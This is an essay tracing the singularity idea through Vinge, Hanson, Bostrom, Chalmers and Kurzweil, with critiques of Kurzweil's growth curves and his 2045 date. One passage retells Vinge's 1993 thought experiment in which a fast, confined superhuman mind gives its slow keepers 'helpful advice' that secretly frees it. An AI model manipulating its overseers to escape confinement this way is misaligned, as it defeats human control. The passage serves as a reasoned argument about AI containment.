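| Claim | Vinge in 1983 and 1993 | Vinge in 1998 |
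|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | People will create it soon, probably between 2005 and 2030 | A plausible eventuality, and part of the definition |
| Verticality | All the old rules may go "in the blink of an eye" | A plausible side effect |
| Unpredictability | The world passes far beyond human understanding | Progress becomes less understandable than before; the stronger claim is only an intuition |

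Vinge kept his prediction of greater-than-human minds almost unchanged, though he worded it more cautiously. He now described the future beyond them as "less understandable" rather than impossible to understand. Hanson found little to object to in the new wording, but he gave up on the debate soon afterwards. As far as he could tell, Vinge's singularity meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about the timing and speed of those changes. That is a little harsh, since Vinge did repeat his argument for a fast transition. But Hanson was right that the concept had become easier to defend because Vinge had dropped most of its alarming claims.

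Vinge still held that the change would be qualitative when Mike Lorrey, another participant, compared the singularity to a horizon. Lorrey argued that it always lies ahead because people's intelligence and foresight grow as they approach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might well see it that way. But he thought "horizon" suggested past technological changes, which the flexible human mind could absorb, whereas this change would probably be as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. He also doubted that someone who became superhuman would still be the same person. One could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, he wrote, but the change is so great that "horizon" seems the wrong word for it.

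Defining the Singularity by superhuman minds requires deciding what counts as one. Damien Sullivan argued in the open discussion that companies and markets already qualify. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a chief executive's decisions depend on more prior thinking than any one mind could do. By that standard, the Singularity happened long ago, as the man in the audience in 1982 had thought. The argument is hard to dismiss because Vinge's own second route, a network of computers and users, also involves a group. Vinge's second point provides a reply, because engineers can explain a 747 to one another part by part, whereas superhuman progress presumably couldn't be explained that way. But the definition then depends on how much people can understand, which was already in dispute.

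Vinge also took seriously the possibility that none of this would happen. He listed likelihoods that he called foolish to bet on, placing a very sudden transition first and a future in which people never learned to manage complex software second. For that second future he invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. A million-fold improvement in hardware is about twenty doublings, so it would improve software by only about twenty equal steps. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce linear progress and no runaway.

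Vinge suggested watching how programmers worked. If they kept specifying every step, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems came from less predictable methods borrowed from biology, and people began to describe them as they describe animals, the Singularity was probably on its way. Engineers now train large neural networks on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which fits his second description fairly well.

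## Faster minds and better minds

Vinge compared the coming change to the step from chimpanzee to human, which assumes that minds can differ in kind. If minds differ only in speed and memory, a patient person could in principle follow anything a superhuman mind thought. The Singularity would then bring much more intelligence of a familiar sort, and the apparent change in kind would be partly an illusion.

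### A dog with a thousand years to think

Vinge took up the question in 1993 while discussing a suggestion by Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised nanotechnology, that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with masters who thought a million times more slowly. A prisoner could spend ten years planning while little more than five minutes passed for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

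Vinge called a mind weakly superhuman if it thought like a human but much faster, and strongly superhuman if it was better than human in more than speed. He expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would be about 57,000 years of experience. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

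Strong superhumanity is harder to describe, so Vinge used the analogy of a mind less capable than ours, a dog's, sped up many times. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked, clearly expecting the answer to be no. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours.

The dog starts with a good nose, a memory for places and people, and some skill at getting what it wants. Speed lets it use these abilities more often but doesn't give it language, and without language it can't put what it learned in year 10 into a form that it can examine in year 500. Larger numbers don't help either, since the several hundred million dogs alive today together live several hundred million years every year, and they haven't discovered arithmetic. Chislenko made the same point about software in 1998, writing that if programmers could model a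 small insect's intelligence, a million times more memory and processing speed would only give them a lot of very fast insects.

Speed therefore multiplies the abilities a mind already has but does not add new ones. Vinge's example compares only dogs and people, so it does not show whether a superhuman mind would have abilities that people lack in the way that dogs lack language. People have noticed no such gap, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since dogs presumably do not notice that they lack language.

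Discovering something is also different from learning it. A person born 50,000 years ago who lived alone for a thousand years would probably not have discovered calculus, but a baby from the same period could probably have learned it at a modern school. A dog can neither discover calculus nor learn it. Nobody can yet test how much people could learn from a superhuman teacher, because none exists.

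Vinge added in brackets that a dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up. On this view, the way a mind is organised determines what speed can achieve. The possibility of rewiring also weakens the analogy, because a dog can't rewire itself, but people study brains and write programs. A person with a thousand years to spare might spend them working out how to become something better.

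### What a better mind might be like

Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence was about weakly superhuman minds, and that strong superhumanity was a better guide to the world after the Singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable rates, some far faster than speech. They might copy or merge parts of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. In a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies in the debate Hanson organised, Vinge compared such minds with bacteria, which exchange genes across very different types, and with companies, whose knowledge can outlive them. A very large mind might form to work on one extremely complex problem, then break up into smaller minds, perhaps of human size, for tasks that needed more mobility.

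Some of these are still differences of degree. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second, and Vinge thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million, or 25,000 times as much. Nobody knows whether two people who communicated at that rate would understand things that neither could understand alone, or would only reach the same conclusions sooner. Merging and dividing look more like a difference in kind, but they most obviously change identity, and a being with no fixed boundary could be very strange without being more intelligent than a group of human researchers who work well together.

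In a post in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge applied his distinction to uploads, human minds copied into computers. He wrote that uploading, at its most conservative, gives only weak superhumanity, because the copies would be faster but would not become much greater within themselves. They would still be superhuman in a way to everyone outside.

### Have people already crossed the last threshold?

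In his reply to the goldfish comparison, Hanson allowed for one difference in kind, between minds capable of general abstract thought and minds with only particular skills, and he counted people among the former. He relied on theories of language, logic and computation, which sharply distinguish fairly general systems from much more restricted ones.

A standard example from the theory of computation shows how sharp such a line can be. A machine with ten internal states and nowhere to write anything down cannot always decide whether a row of opening and closing brackets matches. It has to distinguish eleven situations, from no opening brackets up to ten, so it must be in the same state after two different numbers of brackets, say four and seven. If four closing brackets follow, it will give the same answer both times, although the row matches in only one case. Running the machine a million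 times faster would not help, because the proof does not involve time. A machine with more states would fail in the same way on longer rows, but one with a notepad of unlimited length can count brackets to any depth.

In Hanson's account, animals have impressive skills but little ability to abstract, computers in 1998 had general capabilities but few useful skills, and people combine useful skills with general capabilities. He wrote that even very stupid programs can take in almost anything people explain in enough detail. He allowed that understanding the most competitive new minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to people.

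Crossing one threshold does not rule out another above it. Damien Sullivan gave a reason to think there is none when he replied to Yudkowsky's claim that superhuman "Powers" would have thoughts that people are inherently unable to understand. Turing had shown in 1936 that one machine with a finite list of rules and unlimited tape can imitate any other such machine, given a description of it. General-purpose computers can all compute the same things if they have enough memory, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules.

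Sullivan concluded that a superhuman mind would differ from a human one in degree, as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. He saw no evidence of a difference in kind above the human level, like the difference between any computer and a wristwatch. He pictured the truths that a mind can prove as a branching tree. A Power might be born knowing everything humans know by instinct, and find infinite numbers as obvious as people find counting. It would reach further branches sooner, but a person with enough time and interest could reach them too. Sullivan called this a very vague thesis and admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

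Turing's result proves less about minds than this suggests, because even simple machines are universal in his sense. A home computer from 1981 is universal, apart from its limited memory, and understands nothing. The computer that ran Vinge's fast dog would be universal too, but the dog would still have no language. A universal machine can run any program that someone supplies, but it need not be able to find the program itself or understand what it does.

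A thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, published in 1980, illustrates the difference. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in reply to the ones he receives. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle used the example to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many philosophers reject that conclusion because they think the whole system might understand Chinese, but they usually agree that the man doesn't. In the same way, a clerk could work through a superhuman mind's program step by step and write down its conclusions without understanding any of them.

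The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, made a stronger claim that avoids this problem. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind can understand. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replied that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have long done. He thought that proposing a limit no computer could overcome was in effect claiming that the world is inexplicable, which he regarded as an appeal to the supernatural.

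The last step of this reply needs more argument. If some minds could grasp an explanation that people could not, the world would still be explicable, though not entirely to people. Deutsch can exclude this only by assuming that all minds capable of explanation can explain the same things, which is the point in dispute. The best evidence for his assumption is the success of science. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people have used them to work out how stars shine and how cells copy their genes. But people might be unable to tell a subject beyond their understanding from any other unsolved problem.

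### Understandable in a million years

Sullivan claimed only that people could follow a Power if they had enough time and data. A practical reply is that if a person would need a million years to understand something, they can't understand it in any sense that matters to them. Suppose a superhuman mind takes 10¹⁵ elementary steps a second, and a clerk with a pencil works through one step a second without rest. The clerk would need about 32 million years to follow one second of the mind's thought.

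Memory creates a similar difficulty. Sullivan allowed that some ideas might have more parts than a human mind could hold at once. Mathematics already has something like this in the proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 with a computer that checked more than a thousand cases. Other mathematicians understand the method and accept the result, but no one holds the whole proof in mind.

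Yudkowsky extended the argument about time in one of the posts in Finney and colleagues. He asked whether sceptics would accept that the world in a million or a billion years would look to people today as if it had been through a singularity. Anyone who agrees accepts that the world could become unknowable and objects only to the date. Minds that ran a million times faster than human ones would live through a million years in one year, so even weak superhumanity might produce a world that people could not follow.

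But learning is much quicker than discovery. Physics took more than two thousand years to get from Aristotle to quantum mechanics, and a student can learn the main steps in under ten years. People might need far less than a million years to learn what fast minds had discovered in a million, if someone taught them.

Vinge replied to Sullivan without trying to refute his argument. He said he didn't expect superhumans to work out first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers, and he put such feats in a different category of progress. He also admitted that several of his points against Hanson assumed that superhuman minds would resemble distributed computer systems. His milder claim, that progress would become less understandable, is compatible with Sullivan's argument, because superhuman thought could be understandable to humans in principle and still be too difficult for anyone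 alive at the time.

### Getting from faster to better

Even if better minds are possible, fast minds might not produce them quickly. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 debate, thought weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI, because engineers would only have to speed it up. He doubted that strong superhumanity would follow so easily. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not yet used it to make people more intelligent. A very fast human mind would still have a limited imagination, have trouble with long chains of reasoning, and have to wait for the results of experiments. He also thought a community of people could do as well as a single fast thinker by sharing out the work.

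Sharing work among more people helps only if they can do the parts at the same time. Suppose designing a better mind takes 100 steps, and each step depends on the one before. If each step takes one researcher a year of thought, a thousand ordinary researchers would still need 100 years, but a single researcher who thought a thousand times faster would need about five weeks. Experiments could remove much of this advantage, as More suggested. If every step also required a month in the laboratory, the fast researcher would need more than eight years.

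Cognitive science also has a short record. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day, far longer than the field has existed. The field's failure to improve human intelligence is therefore weak evidence about what such a mind could do, unless researchers lack good ideas or experimental results rather than time. In More's view, better ideas about intelligence did matter most, and faster thinking would make no major difference without them. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries, though each would become easier once the first strongly superhuman minds existed.

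### Two explosions and three forms of superintelligence

Chalmers separated the two kinds of improvement in *The Singularity* (2010). Machines design faster machines in a speed explosion, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series, and more intelligent ones in an intelligence explosion, as in Good's argument. Chalmers noted that either could happen without the other, but he also imagined both together, with each machine taking two years of its own time to design one that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The table compares that case with each explosion alone, starting from a speed and intelligence of 1.

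| | Speed explosion only | Intelligence explosion only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new machine | Twice as fast | 10 per cent more intelligent | Twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent |
| Time for ten generations | Just under 4 years | 20 years | Just under 4 years |
| Speed after ten generations | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Intelligence after ten generations | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| If the process never stops | Speed becomes infinite after 4 years, and intelligence stays the same | Intelligence passes every level but is finite at every date | Both become infinite after 4 years |

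A speed explosion alone produces only weak superhumanity, while an intelligence explosion alone could in time produce minds that are far better than human ones but no faster.

The figure of 10 per cent assumes a scale of intelligence that extends beyond people, and nobody has one. Hanson had raised this problem in 1998, in a post in Finney and colleagues. Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if the quality of thought improved as well as its speed, and Hanson answered that there was little to discuss until Yudkowsky explained how improvements in quality would grow. Chalmers tried to avoid the problem by leaving general intelligence out of the argument. He needed only some mental capacity, G, such that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again. If G grows without limit, other abilities that depend on it should grow too, but that doesn't show that a new kind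 of ability would appear.

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in about one working day.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system.
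- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly more intelligent in a qualitative sense.

Bostrom's speed superintelligence is essentially Vinge's weak superhumanity, and his quality superintelligence is close to Vinge's strong superhumanity. Collective superintelligence resembles the companies and markets that Sullivan counted as superhuman in 1998, but no existing organisation meets Bostrom's standard for it.

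Bostrom argued that quality superintelligence is possible by pointing to animals, as Vinge had, and to people who lack one particular mental ability. People with congenital amusia, for example, may have normal hearing and intelligence but be unable to recognise a simple tune. Recognising tunes must therefore depend on specialised brain circuits as well as general brainpower. Bostrom inferred that there might be possible talents that no human has, and that some could be enormously useful.

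This is better evidence than the dog, because these people have language and can reason abstractly, but it doesn't refute Hanson or Deutsch. A person with amusia can compare the written notes of two pieces and work out that they are the same tune. General reasoning is a slow substitute for the missing talent, and the person still can't hear the resemblance. Bostrom had suggested something similar in 1998, writing that people might predict much of what superhuman minds would do and still have no intuitive idea of what those minds' lives were like.

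Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A fast human-like mind might therefore build a better mind, even if it could never do that mind's work itself. Dogs could not build one, however fast or numerous they were. Max More accepted that people would probably build a better mind eventually, but he disagreed with Vinge about whether the last step would take weeks or centuries.

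## Kurzweil's exponential curves and the year 2045

Vinge and his critics argued about superhuman minds mostly by analogy, with goldfish, dogs and butterflies, while Kurzweil used graphs. He had invented machines that read print and recognised speech, and in a talk published as Edge's *The Singularity* he explained that studying technology trends had helped him time his inventions. He arrived at his Singularity by extending those trends, so it looks more quantitative than Vinge's, but he also expected a qualitative change in which people would merge with machines.

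### When Kurzweil took up the word

Kurzweil's first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with machines more intelligent than people. He later wrote that he had found it difficult to look beyond this "event horizon". In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he proposed the law of accelerating returns and forecast human-level machines by 2029. Few people seem to have linked him with the word "singularity" then. Hanson, for example, did not invite him to the 1998 debate on Vinge's concept.

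By January 2001 the word was central to Kurzweil's argument. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described the Singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In February, a message to the Extropians list, *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, reproduced the essay under the title "The Singularity is Near: A Book Précis". A November 2001 interview, *Kurzweil's law* (2001), announced the book for 2002, but Viking did not publish it until September 2005.

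Kurzweil did not claim to have invented the term. His essay credits von Neumann, Good and Vinge, but it does not mention Ulam and cuts the words about the mode of human life from Ulam's sentence. It dates Vinge's use of the word to his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), three years after his *Omni* column. In an online question session, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), Kurzweil said von Neumann had expected technology to reach "almost infinite power", a claim that is not in Ulam's sentence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil thanked Moravec, Max More and Damien Broderick for checking the book's scientific content.

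### The law step by step

The law of accelerating returns has four parts:

1. People use the best tools of one period to make the tools of the next, so progress speeds up. Engineers, for example, use computers to design better computers.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it, which speeds it up again.
3. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-curve.
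4. As a method approaches its limits, people look harder for a replacement. The new method starts another S-curve, and the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

Kurzweil applied the idea of exponential growth to life as well as to machines. In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) wrote that evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create the next generation of technology.

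Kurzweil thought people underestimate exponential growth because a short stretch of the curve looks straight. *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives the example of biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome. At that speed, the whole genome would have taken 10,000 years. But if the amount sequenced doubled every year, the work would be finished in the fourteenth year. The actual project took slightly less than its planned fifteen years.

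Kurzweil's main example was computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law, which concerns integrated circuits, covered only the last part of this trend. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

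He also claimed that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate, because the overall rate was doubling every decade. Ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years. This counts each decade at its final rate, and a smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. The case for the law is much stronger for computing, where anyone can look up a machine's price and speed, than for technology as a whole, where nobody has a unit for progress.

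### The equations

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil used V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Moravec had used the same letters in his 1999 equations, but he assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. Kurzweil assumed only that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

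dW/dt = c₁c₂W,

which is ordinary exponential growth. Moravec's version becomes infinite on a date, and Kurzweil's never does.

Kurzweil's data seemed to show faster growth than this, since the doubling time had been shrinking. He therefore added N, the amount people spend on computing, which grows exponentially as c₃e^(c₄t). If knowledge grows in proportion to N times V, then

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.

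The solution is W = A exp(Be^(c₄t)), where A and B are constants. Kurzweil called this a double exponential, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The 2001 essay mistakenly gives the solution as (b^(ct))^(dt), which simplifies to b^(cdt²), whose growth rate rises only linearly. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, gives the correct form.

For S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, he fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines:

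S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table gives its values for five years, with the doubling times they imply.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Every value on Kurzweil's exponential curves is finite, as he acknowledged. In 2001 he wrote that mathematically there is no discontinuity and that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he estimated the universe's computing capacity at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

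The appendix also shows that a small change to the model, to dW/dt = W², would make knowledge infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He then derived the double exponential a second way, from the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this too high, because the internet does not become twice as valuable to each user when it doubles in size, and he used n log n instead. Applied to knowledge, his rule gives a growth rate of W + W ln W, which keeps W finite at every date. Metcalfe's rule would have given a term in W², and therefore a singularity in the mathematical sense, with knowledge becoming infinite on a particular date.

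### How he reached 2045

The 2001 essay does not contain the year 2045. It gives 2023 for the power of one human brain for $1,000, and 2049 for the power of all human brains at the same price. By the online chat of June 2002, Kurzweil had settled on the mid-2040s. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, wrote that he "set the date" as 2045, and that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book, starts with a single brain:

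- **One brain.** In 2001, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ a second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, his estimate of what a computer would need to do the work of every brain region.
- **All brains.** Ten billion people, a rounded-up figure, make 10²⁶ calculations per second.
- **The price.** By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
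- **The year's total.** People will spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. The new machines of one year will therefore do 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the human total.

The billion is the number of thousands in a trillion. It doesn't measure how much machine intelligence it takes to transform human life. AI Impacts found it unclear why the singularity should happen at this ratio and not in the early 2030s, when, on the same assumptions, a year's new machines would first match all human brains. The billionfold ratio might work as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened.

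Yudkowsky raised a similar problem in the 2002 chat. He asked why superintelligent machines would arrive in 2029 and the Singularity only in the 2040s. Kurzweil replied that a machine able to pass for human in conversation would not transform history at once. He said that such machines would first have to become numerous and improve, and that nanotechnology would have to mature. His answer explains the delay but not why it should last sixteen years.

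The price trend does not quite fit the date either. The formula in the book's appendix gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045, about one-fortieth of what the calculation requires. With annual spending of a trillion dollars, the machines built in 2045 would have 24 million times the power of all human brains, and the ratio would reach a billion in about 2049.

Kurzweil could reply that four years hardly matter. He pointed out in 2001 that if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he thought, machines would match it only about nine years later, and that a factor of a million would delay them by 17 years. This tolerance for error is a strength of arguments from exponential growth, but it depends on the growth continuing at his rate. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a thousandfold error would mean a delay of 20 years.

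Computing has become cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does some 80 trillion ordinary calculations a second. That is about 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, or 1/200 of what his formula gives for 2023. The low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use closes part of the gap. In a talk collected in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he counted a 75-quadrillion-fold improvement since 1939. This works out to 56 doublings in about 85 years, an average of one every eighteen months, but under his formula the doubling time should have fallen below a year by the early 2020s.

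### People who become machines

Kurzweil divided history into six epochs: Physics and Chemistry, Biology and DNA, Brains, Technology, The Merger of Human Technology with Human Intelligence, and The Universe Wakes Up. The Singularity belongs to the fifth, in which people merge with their technology, a prediction that critics of the curves often ignore. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns the matter and energy of the universe into something that thinks. His smooth curve therefore spans several qualitative changes, because each epoch begins with a new way of storing and processing information.

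He expected the merger to begin with people injecting or swallowing nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells. Billions of them would settle in the brain's capillaries, where they could replace sensory signals with those of a virtual world and create new connections between neurons. The biological part of a person's mind would stay about the same, while the machine part doubled in power every year. If the two parts were equal in 2030, the machine part would be about 1,000 times as powerful as the biological part by 2040 and 33,000 times as powerful by 2045.

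Kurzweil still regarded the result as human, because it would grow out of human civilisation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes him promising that people will be funnier and better at music.

Kurzweil was less sure whether the enhanced person would be the same person. In the 2001 essay, he compared himself to the pattern that water makes around rocks in a stream. The water is always changing, but the pattern stays, so a machine with his pattern might be him. But if someone scanned his brain while he slept and built a copy, he would wake up as the old Ray and would not agree to die because a new Ray existed. In another case, surgeons replace his brain a little at a time, and neither he nor his friends notice a change. At the end, the old brain is gone and a machine with the same pattern exists, just as if the surgeons had made a copy and destroyed the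 original. Kurzweil left the puzzle unsolved, although people would benefit from merging with machines only if they survived the merger.

The "rupture" also depends on how people scale the graph. Kurzweil described the Singularity as the "nearly vertical" phase of exponential growth, but an exponential curve has no such phase. A graph of 2^t from year 10 to year 20 has the same shape as one from year 0 to year 10 if its vertical scale is 1,024 times larger. The apparent bend before the explosion therefore moves when someone redraws the axes. The percentage growth rate of a double exponential does rise over time, but that curve has no special point either.

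In 2005, Kurzweil placed the Singularity at the point where progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. In his account, whether this is a break depends on the observer, and people who had merged with the machines would pass 2045 without noticing one. His Singularity is therefore partly a claim about understanding, like Vinge's.

### Where Kurzweil and Vinge disagree

Vinge accepted this last point in the 2002 chat. He recalled Moravec's remark that anyone who rides the curve of improving intellect will see no singularity. But Vinge thought people with ordinary minds would be left behind, and that one generation of superhuman minds might follow another within weeks. Kurzweil expected a gradual process, with machines matching people in 2029 and the singularity coming about sixteen years later.

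They also disagreed about who would become superhuman. Vinge had listed amplifying human intelligence as one possible route, while Kurzweil expected it to happen, saying "we will evolve into the machines." He thought people who declined would live comfortably because superintelligences would serve them with a trivial part of their capacity. Gardner Dozois, the science-fiction editor who hosted the chat, asked why superintelligences would bother. Kurzweil replied that they would value their heritage, as people value things from the past. Vinge mentioned Yudkowsky's answer, that someone would have designed them to like people. Vinge found the happy outcome plausible but was not convinced that any scenario was the most likely. He was also not sure that an enhanced human would be safer than a machine, because people have "so much bloody baggage".

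Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. He compared this to drawing conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. His 2005 book has sections on food, work, play and warfare after the Singularity. But in the chat he agreed with Vinge that "by definition, we cannot describe processes whose intelligence exceeds our own". The two positions are compatible if he meant that people can describe what superhuman minds will do for them but not how those minds think. Most of his predictions describe machines fulfilling wishes people already have, such as health, wealth and long life.

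### S-curves and milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve. He argued that a process at the point where Kurzweil expected an explosion would have only about a hundredfold growth left.

For computing, that limit was too low. In 2001, when Kurzweil thought the explosive phase was beginning, $1,000 bought a few billion calculations per second, and by 2022 it bought more than 10,000 times as many. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expected a new one to take over each time. Modis's general objection still applies, because a chain of S-curves gives steady exponential growth only if each replacement arrives on time and has a much higher ceiling. If a replacement came twenty years late, for example, progress would stop for twenty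 years.

Kurzweil argued that the overall trend is predictable even though single inventions are not, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any molecule. But a gas contains an enormous number of molecules that obey fixed laws, while his history of computing contains only five technologies and four replacements. He expected the next replacement, a switch to three-dimensional processors, by 2019. Manufacturers instead kept shrinking nearly flat transistors at a slower pace, stacked memory chips in layers, and put thousands of simple processors side by side.

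The evidence from before computers is weaker. Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and found that the gaps between them shrank steadily. The result depends on who chooses the milestones. Suppose someone lists memorable events from 1,000 days ago, 100 days ago, 10 days ago and yesterday. The gaps are 900, 90 and 9 days, so events seem to speed up towards today, as they would on whatever day the person wrote the list. When accused of selecting milestones to fit his curve, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources, including Modis. This shows that he did not pick the events to suit himself, but the compilers all lived at about the same time and knew far more about recent events than distant ones, so they could easily share the same bias.

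In January 2001, Kurzweil wrote that the economic growth of the 1990s was not a bubble and that American productivity was entering the steep part of its exponential curve. Productivity growth had risen from 1.6 per cent a year before 1994 to 2.4 per cent or more. A recession began within weeks. He could dismiss that as a short cycle, but productivity grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year in the fifteen years after 2004. Cheaper computing did not raise productivity across the economy in the way he expected.

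### Software and the complexity of the brain

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, accepted that processors, memory and bandwidth were improving exponentially, but denied that quality was. He argued that software was unwieldy and brittle, and that some programs responded to a key press more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier.

Kurzweil replied in 2001 that anyone who believed this should try to work on an old computer. He gave the example of speech recognition programs: in 1985, one with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, and by 2001 one with 100,000 words cost $50. He also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, which supports Lanier's argument more than his own. If that rate held from 2001 to 2045, programmers would become about 160 times as productive, while hardware that doubled every year would improve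 18 trillion times. Kurzweil's essay shows exponential improvement in the speech programs' price and vocabulary, but its table describes their accuracy, which matters most to users, only as poor, fair and good.

Kurzweil's main answer was that programmers could copy the methods of the brain instead of inventing intelligent software themselves. Scanners were improving exponentially, and he expected effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized this step in a 2011 article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". They argued that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of nature, and that science faces a "complexity brake". The more researchers learn about a system like the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to make progress, so understanding slows down while computers speed up. Evolution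 had shaped each brain structure for its particular job, so researchers could not study one part and multiply it, as they could with a memory chip.

Kurzweil answered within days that the brain cannot be that complicated, because its design must fit in the genome. He had used the same argument against Lanier, putting the whole genome at 23 million bytes once repetition is removed. The connections of an adult brain contain about a million times more information, so the genome must specify simple patterns that repeat many times and then organise themselves through experience.

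This is a good argument against the idea that every connection needs its own explanation. The patterns may still be hard to understand, because short rules can have results that nobody can foresee. The rules of Go fit on one page, yet people studied the game for more than two thousand years without exhausting it.

By 2026, researchers still had no effective models of every region of the brain, as the complexity brake would suggest. Allen and Greaves were right about this route, which Kurzweil preferred, but they underestimated the alternative. Engineers had trained large neural networks to write fluently and do much of the work of programmers, without first understanding how the brain does either. In 2001, Kurzweil had named neural networks among the self-organising methods that could supplement the study of the brain.

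### A fixed date with a changing meaning

In 2024 Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he told the *Guardian* he stood by his dates. In the statements from 2022 to 2025, he kept 2029 as the date for human-level machines. He has also kept the 2045 date, but his descriptions of that year have changed. The table includes IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), an undated interview in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, and the summary of the sequel by its publisher, Penguin.

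| Source | What happens by 2045 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | One year's new machine intelligence is a billion times all human intelligence |
| IEET, 2011 | The intelligence of the human-machine civilisation has grown a billionfold |
| Futurism, undated | Humans multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI |
| Penguin, 2024 | People connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent |

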